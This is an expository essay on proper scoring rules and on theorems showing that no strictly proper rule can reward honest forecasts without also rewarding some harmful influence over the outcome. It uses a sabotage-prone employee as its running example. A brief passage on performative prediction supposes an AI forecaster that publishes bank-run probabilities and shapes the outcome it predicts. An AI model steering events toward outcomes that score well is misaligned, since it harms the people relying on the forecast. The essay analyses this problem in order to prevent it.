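# Can a scoring rule reward honest forecasts without rewarding harmful actions? The impossibility results and their limits

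## What are the two requirements, and what does the usual theory assume?

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probabilities the forecaster reported and the outcome that followed. Meteorologists developed such rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe. Good Judgment Open scores its users with one classic rule and Metaculus with another, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. A good rule gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they report the probabilities they actually believe. If the forecaster has some power over the event, the rule should also not make it profitable to bring about an outcome that the person paying would regret. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since the standard rules reward honesty and a flat fee never rewards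 sabotage. A family of theorems shows that, outside some special cases, no rule meets both in full.

Suppose a firm pays an employee to forecast whether a product will ship on time. The managers ask her because she works on the product and knows more than they do, but working on it also lets her delay it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, used a similar example, an in-house market on a product release, to show how rewarding forecasts can reward sabotage. Their other example was a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) note in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* that the US Congress shut down a proposal for such markets over the same worry. There is less evidence that people act on these incentives. Di and colleagues consider the fear that voters would switch sides to win election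 bets, and judge it valid in theory but so far unproven in practice.

The firm is the principal, the party that asks for the forecast and pays for it. It has a utility u over outcomes, which here means that it prefers shipping on time. The employee is the forecaster, and she tries to maximise her expected score.

### Rules that reward honesty

The possible outcomes are numbered 1 to n. The forecaster reports a list of probabilities p = (p_1, …, p_n), and the scoring rule S(p, i) gives her payment when outcome i occurs. If outcomes follow the distribution q, her expected payment is S(p, q) = Σ q_i S(p, i). The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every belief q and every report p, which means she can never raise her expected payment by misreporting her belief. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that any misreport lowers her expected payment.

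The most obvious rule, which pays a forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, fails this test. In an example from Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a weather forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Reporting these probabilities earns her 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 on average, while reporting a 100% chance of sun earns her 0.70, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

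Some rules never penalize honesty but barely encourage it. The zero-one rule gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. Our employee, who believes there is a 70% chance of on-time shipping, expects a score of 0.7 whether she reports 70%, 51% or 99%. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and the firm learns only whether she thinks on-time shipping is more likely than not.

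The quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 in a slightly different form, does better:

S(p, i) = 2p_i − Σ p_j²

For an employee whose real belief is 70%, it gives these payments:

| Reported chance of shipping on time | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.56 |
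| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The loss from reporting p while believing q is Σ (p_j − q_j)², the squared distance between the two, so it is small for a small lie and grows as the lie gets larger.

The other classic is the logarithmic rule, S(p, i) = log p_i. It is also strictly proper, but it punishes overconfidence much more harshly, and a forecaster who gave zero probability to the actual outcome scores minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models, with the sign reversed. The sign often causes confusion because much of the recent statistical literature treats scores as penalties to minimise. Here scores are rewards, as when a firm pays its forecaster, so larger is better.

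### The curve behind every proper rule

These two rules belong to a very large family, and one theorem describes all of it. John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, found a version in 1956 for finitely many outcomes. The general form comes from Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Leaving aside some conditions about infinite payments, a rule is proper exactly when one can write its expected score as

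S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p)

where G is a convex function of the probabilities and g(p) is a subgradient of G at p. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up.

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. It is strictly convex if the line stays above the graph everywhere between those points. A subgradient at p is the slope of a line that touches the graph at p and never rises above it. Where the graph is smooth, that line is the tangent. Setting p = q in the formula makes the last term vanish and leaves S(q, q) = G(q), so G(q) is the honest expected score, which is the score a truthful forecaster expects when outcomes follow q.

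With two outcomes, the theorem can be drawn as a graph, as Neyman also does. The horizontal axis is the chance of shipping on time, from 0 to 1, and G is plotted above it. For the quadratic rule, G(q) = q² + (1 − q)², which is a U-shaped curve with height 1 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. By reporting 70%, the employee selects the tangent to the curve at 0.7. The tangent's height at the right-hand edge, 0.82, is her payment if the product ships on time. Its height at the left-hand edge, 0.02, is her payment if it is late.

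The picture also shows why she can't gain by lying. If she believes 70% and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.56, the height at 0.7 of the tangent drawn at 0.8. Reporting 70% would give her 0.58, the height of the curve itself at 0.7. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no false report can beat the true one. If the curve bends everywhere, every false report has a strictly lower expected score.

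Every proper rule must have this shape. A report fixes the score for each outcome, and the expected score is the average of those scores weighted by q, so it is a straight line when plotted against q. Each possible report gives one such line. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is the height of the highest line at her belief. Her expected score therefore traces the upper edge of these lines, and the upper edge of any collection of straight lines is convex.

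For the logarithmic rule, the curve is G(q) = Σ q_i log q_i, the negative of Shannon's entropy. Like the quadratic bowl, it is lowest where the outcomes are equally likely and highest where one is certain. A better-informed forecaster therefore earns more, which is normally what the principal wants. The curve's strict convexity also causes the conflict with harmless incentives.

### The assumption that nobody can influence the event

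The definition of properness compares different reports while holding the distribution of outcomes, q, fixed. This makes sense only if nothing the forecaster does can affect q.

McCarthy's 1956 paper states the condition as its fourth assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij add that most later work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast itself cannot influence the event either, usually without saying so. Brier had no need to mention the assumption, since he was writing about weather forecasts. McCarthy was thinking of the weather too. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described his old problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he states his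 real probabilities. In the same letter, he considered a contractor whose own efforts decide how a business does, and conjectured that the only way to motivate the contractor fully is to sell him the business.

Waghmare and Ziegel count two scoring rules as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. Such an amount cannot change which report is best. Neyman also allows adding any function of the outcome, because the expert has no control over what happens. Suppose the firm adds a bonus of 1 to the quadratic rule whenever the product is late. The employee's best report is still her true belief, but if she can delay the product, the bonus rewards her for doing so. Once forecasters can influence the outcome, rules that the classical theory treats as equivalent can reward opposite actions.

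### Four routes of influence

A forecast and its outcome can become entangled in several ways, and different theorems govern them.

The employee may act before she reports. If she does nothing, the product has a 70% chance of shipping on time, and under the quadratic rule she reports 70% and expects a score of 0.58. If she first breaks something so that the product is certain to be late, she can report 0% and score 1. Her forecast is honest in both cases. In the picture, sabotage moves her to the left-hand rim of the bowl. The right-hand rim is just as high, so she would also score 1 by making on-time shipping certain. The rule gives her no reason to prefer this to sabotage, so she will choose sabotage if it is easier.

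Other incentives may hold her back. Di and colleagues modelled two employees who each week choose high or low effort on a shared project and then report to a company prediction market, where each report earns its quadratic score minus that of the report before it. When the employees have a separate incentive to choose high or low effort, and its size falls within a certain range, both report truthfully and work as they would have without the market. When they have no such incentive, they may slack and misreport. A modest outside incentive can therefore stop the market from distorting their effort and reports, but it doesn't ensure high effort. If it favours low effort, the employees choose low effort, as they would have without the market.

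She may instead act after reporting. Her action then moves her expected payment along the tangent fixed by her report. After reporting 70%, she gets 0.82 for on-time shipping and 0.02 for a delay, so she gains by helping to prevent a delay. If she had reported 30%, the payments would be reversed. A forecaster who plans ahead can report 0% and then carry out the sabotage, for the same payment of 1 as before, so the order matters most when the chance to act arises only after the report.

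*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a case where people act after the report is made. In a software team, a manager forecasts how long a task will take, using what the worker tells her, and the worker then decides how hard to work. A quadratic rule gives a score of b − (x̂ − x′)², where x̂ is the forecast, x′ is the actual completion time and b is a constant. Under this rule, a worker who could finish in eight days when the forecast is ten scores highest by idling for two days. The paper removes this incentive by adding a term that falls steeply enough as the completion time grows. Because the term depends only on the outcome, adding it makes no difference in the classical theory.

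On the remaining two routes the forecaster does nothing except report. In one, the forecast itself moves the outcome, and economists and computer scientists then call it performative. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers see the figure and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the true probability becomes

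f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast of 30% reassures people a little and lowers the real chance to 24.6%, which makes the forecast wrong. Only 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning forecasts that equal the outcome distribution they bring about. The forecaster now maximises S(p, f(p)), and the proof that honesty is best no longer applies, because it assumes the second argument stays fixed when the report changes.

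On the last route, a decision-maker reads the forecast and acts on it. Boeken and colleagues describe a health authority that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak, while any other forecast lets it happen, so no single number can be correct. The authority can solve this by asking for the chance of an outbreak with distancing and the chance without it. The forecaster can then answer zero and one, and both answers are correct whatever the authority does. The firm could likewise ask for the chance of on-time shipping with and without two extra engineers. Its employee can then influence the outcome without touching the product, because her two forecasts can steer the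 managers' choice, and only the forecast for the option they choose can be checked.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

People who want a forecaster to be safe as well as accurate can mean quite different things by it.

The broadest requirement is that the forecaster should gain nothing from influencing the outcome, whether for good or bad, so her expected score would be the same whatever she did. A flat fee meets this requirement but gives her no incentive to forecast well.

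A weaker requirement is that the scoring rule give no incentive for harmful actions, meaning those that lower the principal's expected utility. Shi and colleagues call a mechanism that meets this requirement principal-aligned. Such a rule may pay the employee for rescuing a late product, but never for delaying one. Bacon and colleagues require much the same thing, since they assume that wages and promotion already encourage effort and ask only that the scoring scheme not work against those incentives. Paying the employee a share of the profits would also meet the requirement, if profits are what the firm cares about, even though the payment would not depend on her forecast.

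The other requirement is honesty despite influence. The reported probabilities should match the real ones, even if the forecaster's actions or the forecast itself affect the outcome. This requirement doesn't rule out harm, since the saboteur who reports 0% meets it perfectly.

The same gap appears in the bank example without any sabotage. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest there, since each comes true. Under the quadratic rule, each has an expected score of 0.82, while the honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.52. The rule therefore gives the same expected score whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail, and the lowest to the honest forecast under which the outcome is most uncertain. Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can rely on a forecast that comes true. Ideally, they would want a powerful AI forecaster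 not to consider its influence on the world or, failing that, to choose good fixed points over bad ones.

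## Why does every strictly proper rule reward some change in the outcome?

No strictly proper rule can make a forecaster indifferent to every change she could bring about in the outcome's probabilities.

Suppose the outcome follows the distribution q if the forecaster does nothing, but she could change it to q′ without effort or expense. She decides whether to act and then reports honestly. Her expected score is G(q) if she does nothing and G(q′) if she acts, so she gains G(q′) − G(q) by acting. She is indifferent to every possible action only if G is constant. But G can't be constant, because strict properness requires it to be strictly convex.

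### The proof from the definition alone

The same result follows from the definition of strict properness, without the theorem about convex curves. Take any two different distributions, a and b, and let m be their average. A forecaster who reports m when outcomes follow m expects

S(m, m) = ½S(m, a) + ½S(m, b)

Reporting m would be a misreport if outcomes followed a, so S(m, a) is less than S(a, a). Likewise, S(m, b) is less than S(b, b). Therefore

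G(m) < ½G(a) + ½G(b)

and at least one of G(a) and G(b) must be larger than G(m). *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) uses this inequality to show that every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G.

The inequality applies whenever the outcome is uncertain, because any distribution that leaves at least two outcomes possible lies halfway between two others. So if our employee can push the probabilities equally far in either of two opposite directions, at least one of the pushes raises her expected score. For example, if the product has an 80% chance of shipping on time, at least one of two changes must raise her expected score: increasing the chance to 85% or lowering it to 75%. Which one does so depends on the rule, and the principal may be able to choose a rule that rewards only the helpful change.

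With two outcomes, a forecaster can be indifferent between at most two probabilities, because the strictly convex curve of honest expected scores reaches any given height at most twice. Under the quadratic rule, for example, honest forecasts of 80% and 20% have the same expected score. With three outcomes, the distributions that share a quadratic score lie on a circle around the point where all three outcomes are equally likely. The forecaster can shift the probabilities along this circle without changing her expected score, but any shift off the circle changes it.

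### What a rule with constant G pays

Choosing a rule that is proper but not strictly proper would not by itself remove the incentive. Under the zero-one rule, which scores 1 if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise, the employee's honest expected score is the larger of q and 1 − q, so she can still raise it from 0.8 to 1 by turning an 80% chance into a certainty.

To make the employee indifferent to every action, the firm needs a proper rule whose G equals some constant c. Consider a report p that gives every outcome a positive probability. Because the rule is proper, S(p, q) is at most c for every q, including a q that makes outcome i certain, so each payment S(p, i) is at most c. The average of these payments, weighted by p, is S(p, p) = c. If any payment were below c, the average would be too, so they all equal c. The employee receives the same amount whether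 she reports 30% or 80%, and whether the product ships or not.

Reports that call some outcome impossible are a small exception. The rule can include a fine for a forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, since an honest forecaster never expects to pay it. This discourages false claims of certainty, but it gives her no reason to choose one probability between zero and one over another.

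### Helping and sabotage under the quadratic rule

The quadratic rule shows how large the unwanted incentive can be. If p is the chance of shipping on time, the honest expected score is G = p² + (1 − p)². An employee who starts at 80% expects 0.68. If she can change the chance before reporting, her expected score becomes:

| Chance of shipping on time after she acts | Honest expected score | Gain or loss |
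|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | +0.32 |
| 90% | 0.82 | +0.14 |
| 80% (no action) | 0.68 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.82 | +0.14 |
| 0% | 1.00 | +0.32 |

Sabotage lowers the employee's expected payment unless she can push the chance of success below 20%, so an employee with slight influence has reason to help the launch succeed. An employee who can decide the outcome gains 0.32 by guaranteeing either success or failure. Sabotage may well be easier, since one broken component can stop a launch, while guaranteeing success requires every component to work.

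Boeken and colleagues split the expected quadratic loss into two parts, which explains this pattern. In the version used here, an employee who reports r when the real chance is q expects

1 − 2(r − q)² − 2q(1 − q)

The term containing r is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when the report is honest. The last term is a penalty for the uncertainty of the event itself. It is largest when the event's probability is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The forecaster can't change this penalty through the report, but can reduce it by acting to make the outcome more certain.

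### Deterring sabotage by lowering the stakes

So far the employee has acted for free. In practice sabotage takes effort and she might be caught. Let c be the cost to her in dollars, and suppose the firm pays k dollars for each point of score. She now acts only if

k[G(q′) − G(q)] > c

If the chance of success is 80% and complete sabotage costs an employee $100, sabotage pays only when k is above $312.50. An employee who starts at 50% gains more from sabotage, because certainty raises her score by 0.50. To deter her as well, the firm must keep k below $200.

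More generally, suppose every action that changes the outcome distribution costs the forecaster at least c, and k times the difference between the highest and lowest values of G is less than c. Then her best plan is to leave the outcome alone and report honestly. If she changes the distribution from q to q′, she can expect at most kG(q′) − c, because no report beats the honest one. This is less than the kG(q) she can expect from reporting honestly without acting. The argument holds whether she acts before or after reporting. With n possible outcomes, the difference between the highest and lowest values of G is 1 − 1/n for the quadratic rule and log n for the logarithmic rule, which is finite even though the logarithmic rule's penalties have no limit.

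Lower stakes weaken the incentive to be accurate, though an honest report still has a higher expected payment than any other. At $200 a point, an employee who misstates her belief by ten percentage points loses $4 on average, and one who misstates it by five loses $1.

Her reason to investigate weakens too. Suppose she believes there is an 80% chance that the product will be on time, and she can inspect it to find out for certain. After the inspection she will report either 100% or 0% and score 1, so she expects to gain 0.32, the same as she would gain from sabotage. At every belief, the quadratic rule rewards finding out the outcome as much as controlling it. If the stakes are too low to make a $100 act of sabotage worthwhile, they are also too low to justify a $100 inspection.

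A similar limit applies to every strictly proper rule. The value of research is k times the expected increase in G when the forecaster updates on the results, so it can't exceed k times the difference between the highest and lowest values of G. If the firm satisfies the general condition for deterring every action that costs c or more, it therefore also gives the forecaster no reason to do research that costs c or more. Lowering the stakes works best where interfering is expensive and the forecaster already has the information, as an employee close to the project may.

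Outside interests can strengthen or defeat the deterrent, because they change what a person gains or loses by acting. In the model of Di and colleagues, a moderate incentive outside the prediction market keeps both employees truthful whatever the market's opening estimate, but this result depends on the strong assumption that each employee treats the other as short-sighted. Someone who would profit from a delay can even gain from the sabotage itself. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts with a stake in the principal's decision, such as drug companies that benefit if a government stockpiles influenza medicine.

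### Acting after the report

Once the employee submits her forecast, her payment for each outcome is fixed. If she reports 80%, she gets 0.92 for success and −0.28 for failure, so each percentage point she adds to the chance of success raises her expected payment by 0.012. If she reports 20%, she gains the same amount for each point she takes away. If she reports 50%, she gets 0.50 either way and has no stake in the outcome.

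The table compares what she gains by making an outcome certain at different times. In each row, her report is honest when she makes it, and her expected score would be 0.68 if she did not act.

| Situation | Gain from making success certain | Gain from making failure certain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of success, not yet reported | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Has reported 80% | +0.24 | −0.96 |
| 20% chance of success, not yet reported | +0.32 | +0.32 |
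| Has reported 20% | −0.96 | +0.24 |

If the employee unexpectedly gets a chance to interfere after making an optimistic forecast, it therefore does the firm no harm and may even help. After a pessimistic forecast, the same chance gives her a reason to make an already troubled project fail. Interfering after the forecast never earns her more than interfering before it, because she can no longer adjust her report to the new probability.

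If the firm collects all forecasts before anyone can act, it protects itself only against opportunities for sabotage that the forecaster did not foresee. A forecaster who plans ahead can still report 0% and sabotage the launch later.

The same problem arises in elections. Di and colleagues describe a voting game by Chakraborty and Das in which people can trade in a prediction market before they vote. Someone who stays out of the market votes sincerely, but a trader may vote according to her earlier report.

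The person who makes the forecast and the person who acts on it can also collude. In Bacon and colleagues' example of the software manager and worker, the manager's pay still follows a quadratic rule, but the worker's score is twice the forecast minus the actual number of days. The worker loses a point for each extra day if the forecast is fixed, but gains a point for each day that the forecast and the completion date are both pushed back. Suppose the task needs ten days. If the manager forecasts ten and the worker takes ten, the worker scores 10. If the manager forecasts twenty and the worker idles until day twenty, the worker scores 20 and the manager's forecast is still perfect. To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues require the pair's combined score to reward accuracy and never to rise with the completion time.

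### When people predict their own actions

Sometimes the principal wants a forecaster to predict her own behaviour. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) consider a requester who hires people to photograph a particular place and needs to know in advance when they will work. A worker declares today how likely she is to take the photo in the daytime or at night. Tomorrow she sees the weather, chooses a time and receives a reward that depends on her declaration and her choice.

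She also has preferences of her own. In their example, the two options have these values to her before any reward:

| | Sunny (70% chance) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The requester uses the spherical rule, another strictly proper rule, which pays α times the probability she gave to her eventual choice, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The largest possible reward is α. Suppose α is 5 and she plans to work in the daytime if it is sunny, work at night if it rains, and toss a coin if it is cloudy. This plan gives an 80% chance of daytime, which she truthfully declares. Her reward will be 4.85 for daytime and 1.21 for night. On a cloudy day, the reward brings the total value to her of daytime to 9.85 and of night to only 6.21, so she will choose daytime instead of tossing the coin as planned.

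Oka and colleagues call a declaration self-fulfilling if it matches some plan that the worker will still want to follow once she knows the weather. In this example, her best declaration is 90% daytime, and she keeps to it by working in the daytime whether it is sunny or cloudy. Her expected total is 13.33, compared with 12.92 under the coin-tossing plan. She gives up nothing to get the reward, because she had no preference between the two times on cloudy days.

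With α raised to 10, the reward starts to change what she does. She now does best by declaring 100% daytime and taking the photo in the daytime even in the rain. This gives her 18 on average, slightly more than the 17.86 she would get by declaring 90% and working at night when it rains. On a rainy day she gives up something worth 8 to her for a reward of 10.

The main theorem of Oka and colleagues is that every possible worker's best declaration is self-fulfilling if and only if the rule is strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, a worker whose declaration didn't match her planned behaviour could earn more by keeping the plan and correcting the declaration. If she later wanted to depart from the plan, a different plan would have been better from the start. Oka and colleagues prove the converse by considering a worker whose preferences are so strong that no reward affects what she does.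 For her, predicting her own actions is like predicting the weather. If the rule is not strictly proper, then for some pattern of behaviour a false declaration pays her at least as much as the true one.

So when a forecaster influences events only through her own actions, strict properness is still exactly the right condition for an accurate forecast, but it doesn't stop the reward from changing what she does. Oka and colleagues show that the resulting loss, measured by her own preferences, is never more than α, because she would not give up more than the largest reward she could receive in return. This bound applies only to her own loss. The harm to a principal can be far greater, as when an employee wrecks a valuable product to collect a small payment.

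Their simulations show the same pull towards certainty. In one set, workers chose among eight actions and expected one of four scenarios. As the maximum reward rose, they declared fewer of the actions as possible choices. When an unexpected scenario then occurred, they were more likely to stick to an action they had declared. This might help a bus company or an electricity supplier, which needs to know how much demand to prepare for. It doesn't help the firm with a product to launch, because a certain delay is worse for that firm than an uncertain success.

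### One report and one outcome

The proof does not require the forecaster to be indifferent to risk. If she dislikes risk, we can replace each payment with the utility she gets from it. If honest reporting is her only best option, those utilities form a strictly proper scoring rule, so the same argument applies to them.

The result depends on how the principal calculates the payment. The payment depends on one report and one realised outcome, so the expected score of any fixed report is linear in the outcome distribution. The equation S(m, m) = ½S(m, a) + ½S(m, b) holds because of this linearity.

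The theorem fails without this premise. If the firm could observe the real probability q directly, it could pay the employee −(r − q)² for reporting r. An honest report would always earn zero, whatever she had done to the product, and any misreport would earn less. Honesty would be strictly best, and she would gain nothing by changing the outcome. The firm can't pay her this way because the product ships only once, on time or late, and a single outcome doesn't reveal its probability. If the same distribution produced several outcomes, the firm could estimate the penalty for uncertainty and cancel it, which is how Boeken and colleagues avoid the result.

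## Can a rule reward only the changes the principal wants?

A firm that wants its product to ship on time needs only a forecaster who never earns more by doing harm, not one who is indifferent. A strictly proper rule can achieve this if the product can only be on time or late, but no such rule can if there are three or more possible outcomes and the forecaster can shift their probabilities in any direction.

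### Two outcomes and a known preference

Let p be the reported chance of shipping on time. The firm pays the employee 1 − (1 − p)² if the product is on time and −p² if it is late. When the real chance is q, her expected payment is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

Reporting p when she believes q lowers her expected score by (p − q)², so only an honest report maximizes it. Her expected score from honest reporting is G(q) = q². Like the quadratic rule's curve, this one is strictly convex, but it rises all the way from 0 to 1, so she no longer gains by lowering q through sabotage.

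| Chance of shipping on time | Honest score, quadratic rule | Honest score, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An employee who starts at 80% now gains 0.36 by guaranteeing success and loses 0.64 by guaranteeing failure. Sabotage after the report doesn't help either, because an employee who reported probability p earns 2p more if the product ships on time than if it is delayed. Even someone who reported 5% earns slightly more if it ships on time, while someone who reported 0% earns nothing either way.

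The new rule is half the quadratic rule, plus 0.5 if the product is on time and minus 0.5 if it is late. Like the earlier bonus for lateness, these adjustments don't change her best report, but they reward success instead of delay.

A similar bonus makes many other two-outcome rules safe. The payment for success minus the payment for failure equals the slope of G at the reported probability, so a rule is safe if that slope is never negative. For the full quadratic rule, the slope is 4p − 2, which is never lower than −2, so a bonus of 2 for on-time shipping is enough.

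No fixed bonus for success completely repairs the logarithmic rule, because the rule's slope, log(p/(1 − p)), falls without limit as p approaches zero. With a bonus of 5, an employee who thinks success has less than about a 0.67% chance still gains by making failure certain, though the gain is tiny, never more than 0.007.

### A safe disappointment

Suppose the product can be on time, a month late or cancelled, and the firm values these outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. The firm's expected utility under a distribution q is U(q) = Σ q_i u_i.

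The project depends on a new component that is equally likely to work or to get the product cancelled. In the order above, the outcome distribution is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the firm's expected utility is 0.50. The employee can quietly substitute an older, slower component. The product then has a 98% chance of being a month late and a 2% chance of being cancelled, so the distribution becomes (0, 0.98, 0.02) and the firm's expected utility falls to 0.49. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score for an honest forecast rises from 0.50 to about 0.96.

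The firm loses very little here, but the employee gains almost half of the maximum score because she is rewarded for predictability rather than for the value the firm cares about.

With two outcomes, the firm could solve the problem by adding a bonus for the outcome it preferred. It might now try a bonus proportional to utility. The substitution raises the employee's score by 0.46 and lowers the firm's utility by 0.01, so the bonus would have to be at least 46 points per unit of utility. But if the older component carried only a 0.2% risk of cancellation, the substitution would raise the score by 0.496 and lower utility by 0.001, and the bonus would have to be at least 496 points per unit. The harm can be as small as we like while the gain stays close to 0.5, so no fixed rate is large enough for every case.

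Another option is to fine the employee 0.5 whenever the product is a month late, but this still rewards some harmful changes. With the fine, a certain delay and an even gamble between success and cancellation both give her an expected score of 0.50. A project with the distribution (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) is worth 0.50 to the firm, like the other two, but her expected score for it is only 0.125. She can therefore gain by pushing it towards either the certain delay or the gamble, even if this leaves the firm slightly worse off.

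### Acting after the report

The proof that every such repair fails starts with an employee who honestly reports a forecast r that gives every outcome a positive probability. She then finds that she can move a little probability between outcomes. Her report has already fixed three payments: S(r, 1) for finishing on time, S(r, 2) for finishing a month late and S(r, 3) for cancellation.

She takes a small amount of probability away from the month's delay. She gives a fraction t of it to on-time shipping and the rest to cancellation. If t is just below one half, the firm is slightly worse off, because a month's delay is worth exactly as much as an even gamble between the other two outcomes. An aligned rule can't reward this shift, so

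t S(r, 1) + (1 − t) S(r, 3) ≤ S(r, 2)

This holds for every t below one half, so it also holds at one half. The payment for a month's delay is at least the average of the other two payments.

Now she makes the opposite shift. She takes probability from on-time shipping and cancellation, with slightly more than half coming from on-time shipping, and gives it to the month's delay. The firm loses again, so the rule can't reward this shift either. The payment for a month's delay is therefore at most the average of the other two. It has to equal the average:

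S(r, 2) = ½S(r, 1) + ½S(r, 3)

The payment for the middle outcome must lie exactly halfway between the others because its utility does. If the firm valued a month's delay at 0.3, the payment would have to lie 30% of the way from the payment for cancellation to the payment for success. The same argument works for any number of outcomes, and it forces outcomes with equal utility to pay the same. Every payment must therefore have the form

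S(r, i) = a(r)u_i + b(r), with a(r) ≥ 0

If the stake a(r) were negative, the employee would gain by moving probability from the best outcome to the worst. The firm can choose only the stake a(r) and the base payment b(r) for each report.

The quadratic rule breaks this condition. If the report is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the rule scores a month's delay at 0.76 and either other outcome at −0.04. An aligned rule that scored both success and cancellation at −0.04 would have to score the delay at −0.04 too.

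Payments of this form can't make honesty strictly best, as an example shows. The forecasts p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and r = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both imply an expected utility of 0.5. So whether the outcome follows p or r, on average reporting p earns ½a(p) + b(p) and reporting r earns ½a(r) + b(r).

A strictly proper rule must make ½a(p) + b(p) larger than ½a(r) + b(r) when p is true, and smaller when r is true. Neither amount depends on which distribution is true, so the rule cannot do both. An aligned rule can therefore be proper only if it pays the same for both forecasts, and then an employee who believes one of them loses nothing by reporting the other.

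The contradiction never arises with two outcomes of different value, because two forecasts that imply the same expected utility are then the same forecast. With three outcomes, there is a line of different forecasts with the same expected utility. The proof also assumes that the principal prefers some outcomes to others, since otherwise no action is harmful and every rule is aligned.

This argument only requires that the employee can shift the probabilities slightly, in any direction, without giving anything up. Limiting how far she can shift them therefore doesn't restore strict honesty, although it does limit the damage she can do.

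### Acting before the report

The firm could try to avoid the problem by preventing anyone from interfering once the forecasts are in. The employee would then have to act before reporting. She would report honestly and expect G(q), so an aligned rule must never let G rise when the firm's expected utility falls.

The distributions p and r are equally good for the firm, so alignment doesn't directly determine which should score higher. But moving a small amount of probability in r from on-time shipping to cancellation produces a distribution that is worse for the firm than p, so its honest expected score can't be higher than G(p). As the amount moved shrinks to zero, that score approaches G(r), because G is convex and therefore continuous at distributions that give every outcome some chance. So G(r) ≤ G(p). The same argument with p and r exchanged gives G(p) ≤ G(r), so the two scores must be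 equal.

The average of p and r is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which also has an expected utility of 0.5, so it must have the same honest expected score as p and r. But under a strictly proper rule, the honest expected score at the average of two different distributions is always lower than the average of their honest expected scores. Therefore, no strictly proper rule can be aligned, whether the employee acts first or reports first.

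In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same continuity argument to prove a matching result for experts who recommend a course of action. They also note that the argument could fail if the forecaster cares about more than a single number. For example, she might care first about a payment tied to the principal's utility and use an accuracy score only to break exact ties. She would then never accept any harm for the sake of accuracy, but would still have a strict reason to report honestly.

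Money can't reproduce those priorities, because any accuracy bonus the firm adds to the employee's pay, however small, will outweigh some even smaller loss of utility.

### Which rules are left?

The impossibility concerns strictly proper rules, under which honesty is the only best report. Shi and colleagues set out to describe every principal-aligned proper rule, including those under which other reports can do as well in expectation as the honest one. In their setting, several people may each know something about an event and have some influence over it, and the principal asks them for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes.

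For a single forecaster who can make any shift, the argument above already gives such a description. Leaving aside reports that call some outcome impossible, her honest expected score can depend only on the principal's expected utility. It must have the form G(q) = h(U(q)), where h is a convex function that never decreases. If m is the expected utility implied by her report, the rule pays

h(m) + h′(m)(u_i − m)

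where h′(m) is the slope of h at m. This is the general formula for a proper rule, with one number, m, in place of the whole list of probabilities. The slope is the forecaster's stake in the principal's success. Since it is never negative, she never gains from harm.

In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) give an example of a scoring rule for a principal who must choose between several actions. It pays 2mu_i − m², which corresponds to h(m) = m². With utilities between 0 and 1, the stake 2m is never negative. If the only outcomes are worth 1 and 0, then m is the reported chance of success, and the formula gives the two-outcome rule at the start of this section. Chen and Kash credit the two-outcome version to Othman and Sandholm.

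For the product with three outcomes, an employee whose forecast implies an expected utility of 0.5 receives 0.75 if the product is on time, 0.25 if it is a month late and −0.25 if the firm cancels it. She gets this contract whether she reports that the product will certainly be a month late or that it is equally likely to be on time or cancelled. The firm reliably learns what the project is worth. But it would also like to know whether to book a launch event for the planned date, and the rule gives her no reason to reveal which of the two forecasts she believes.

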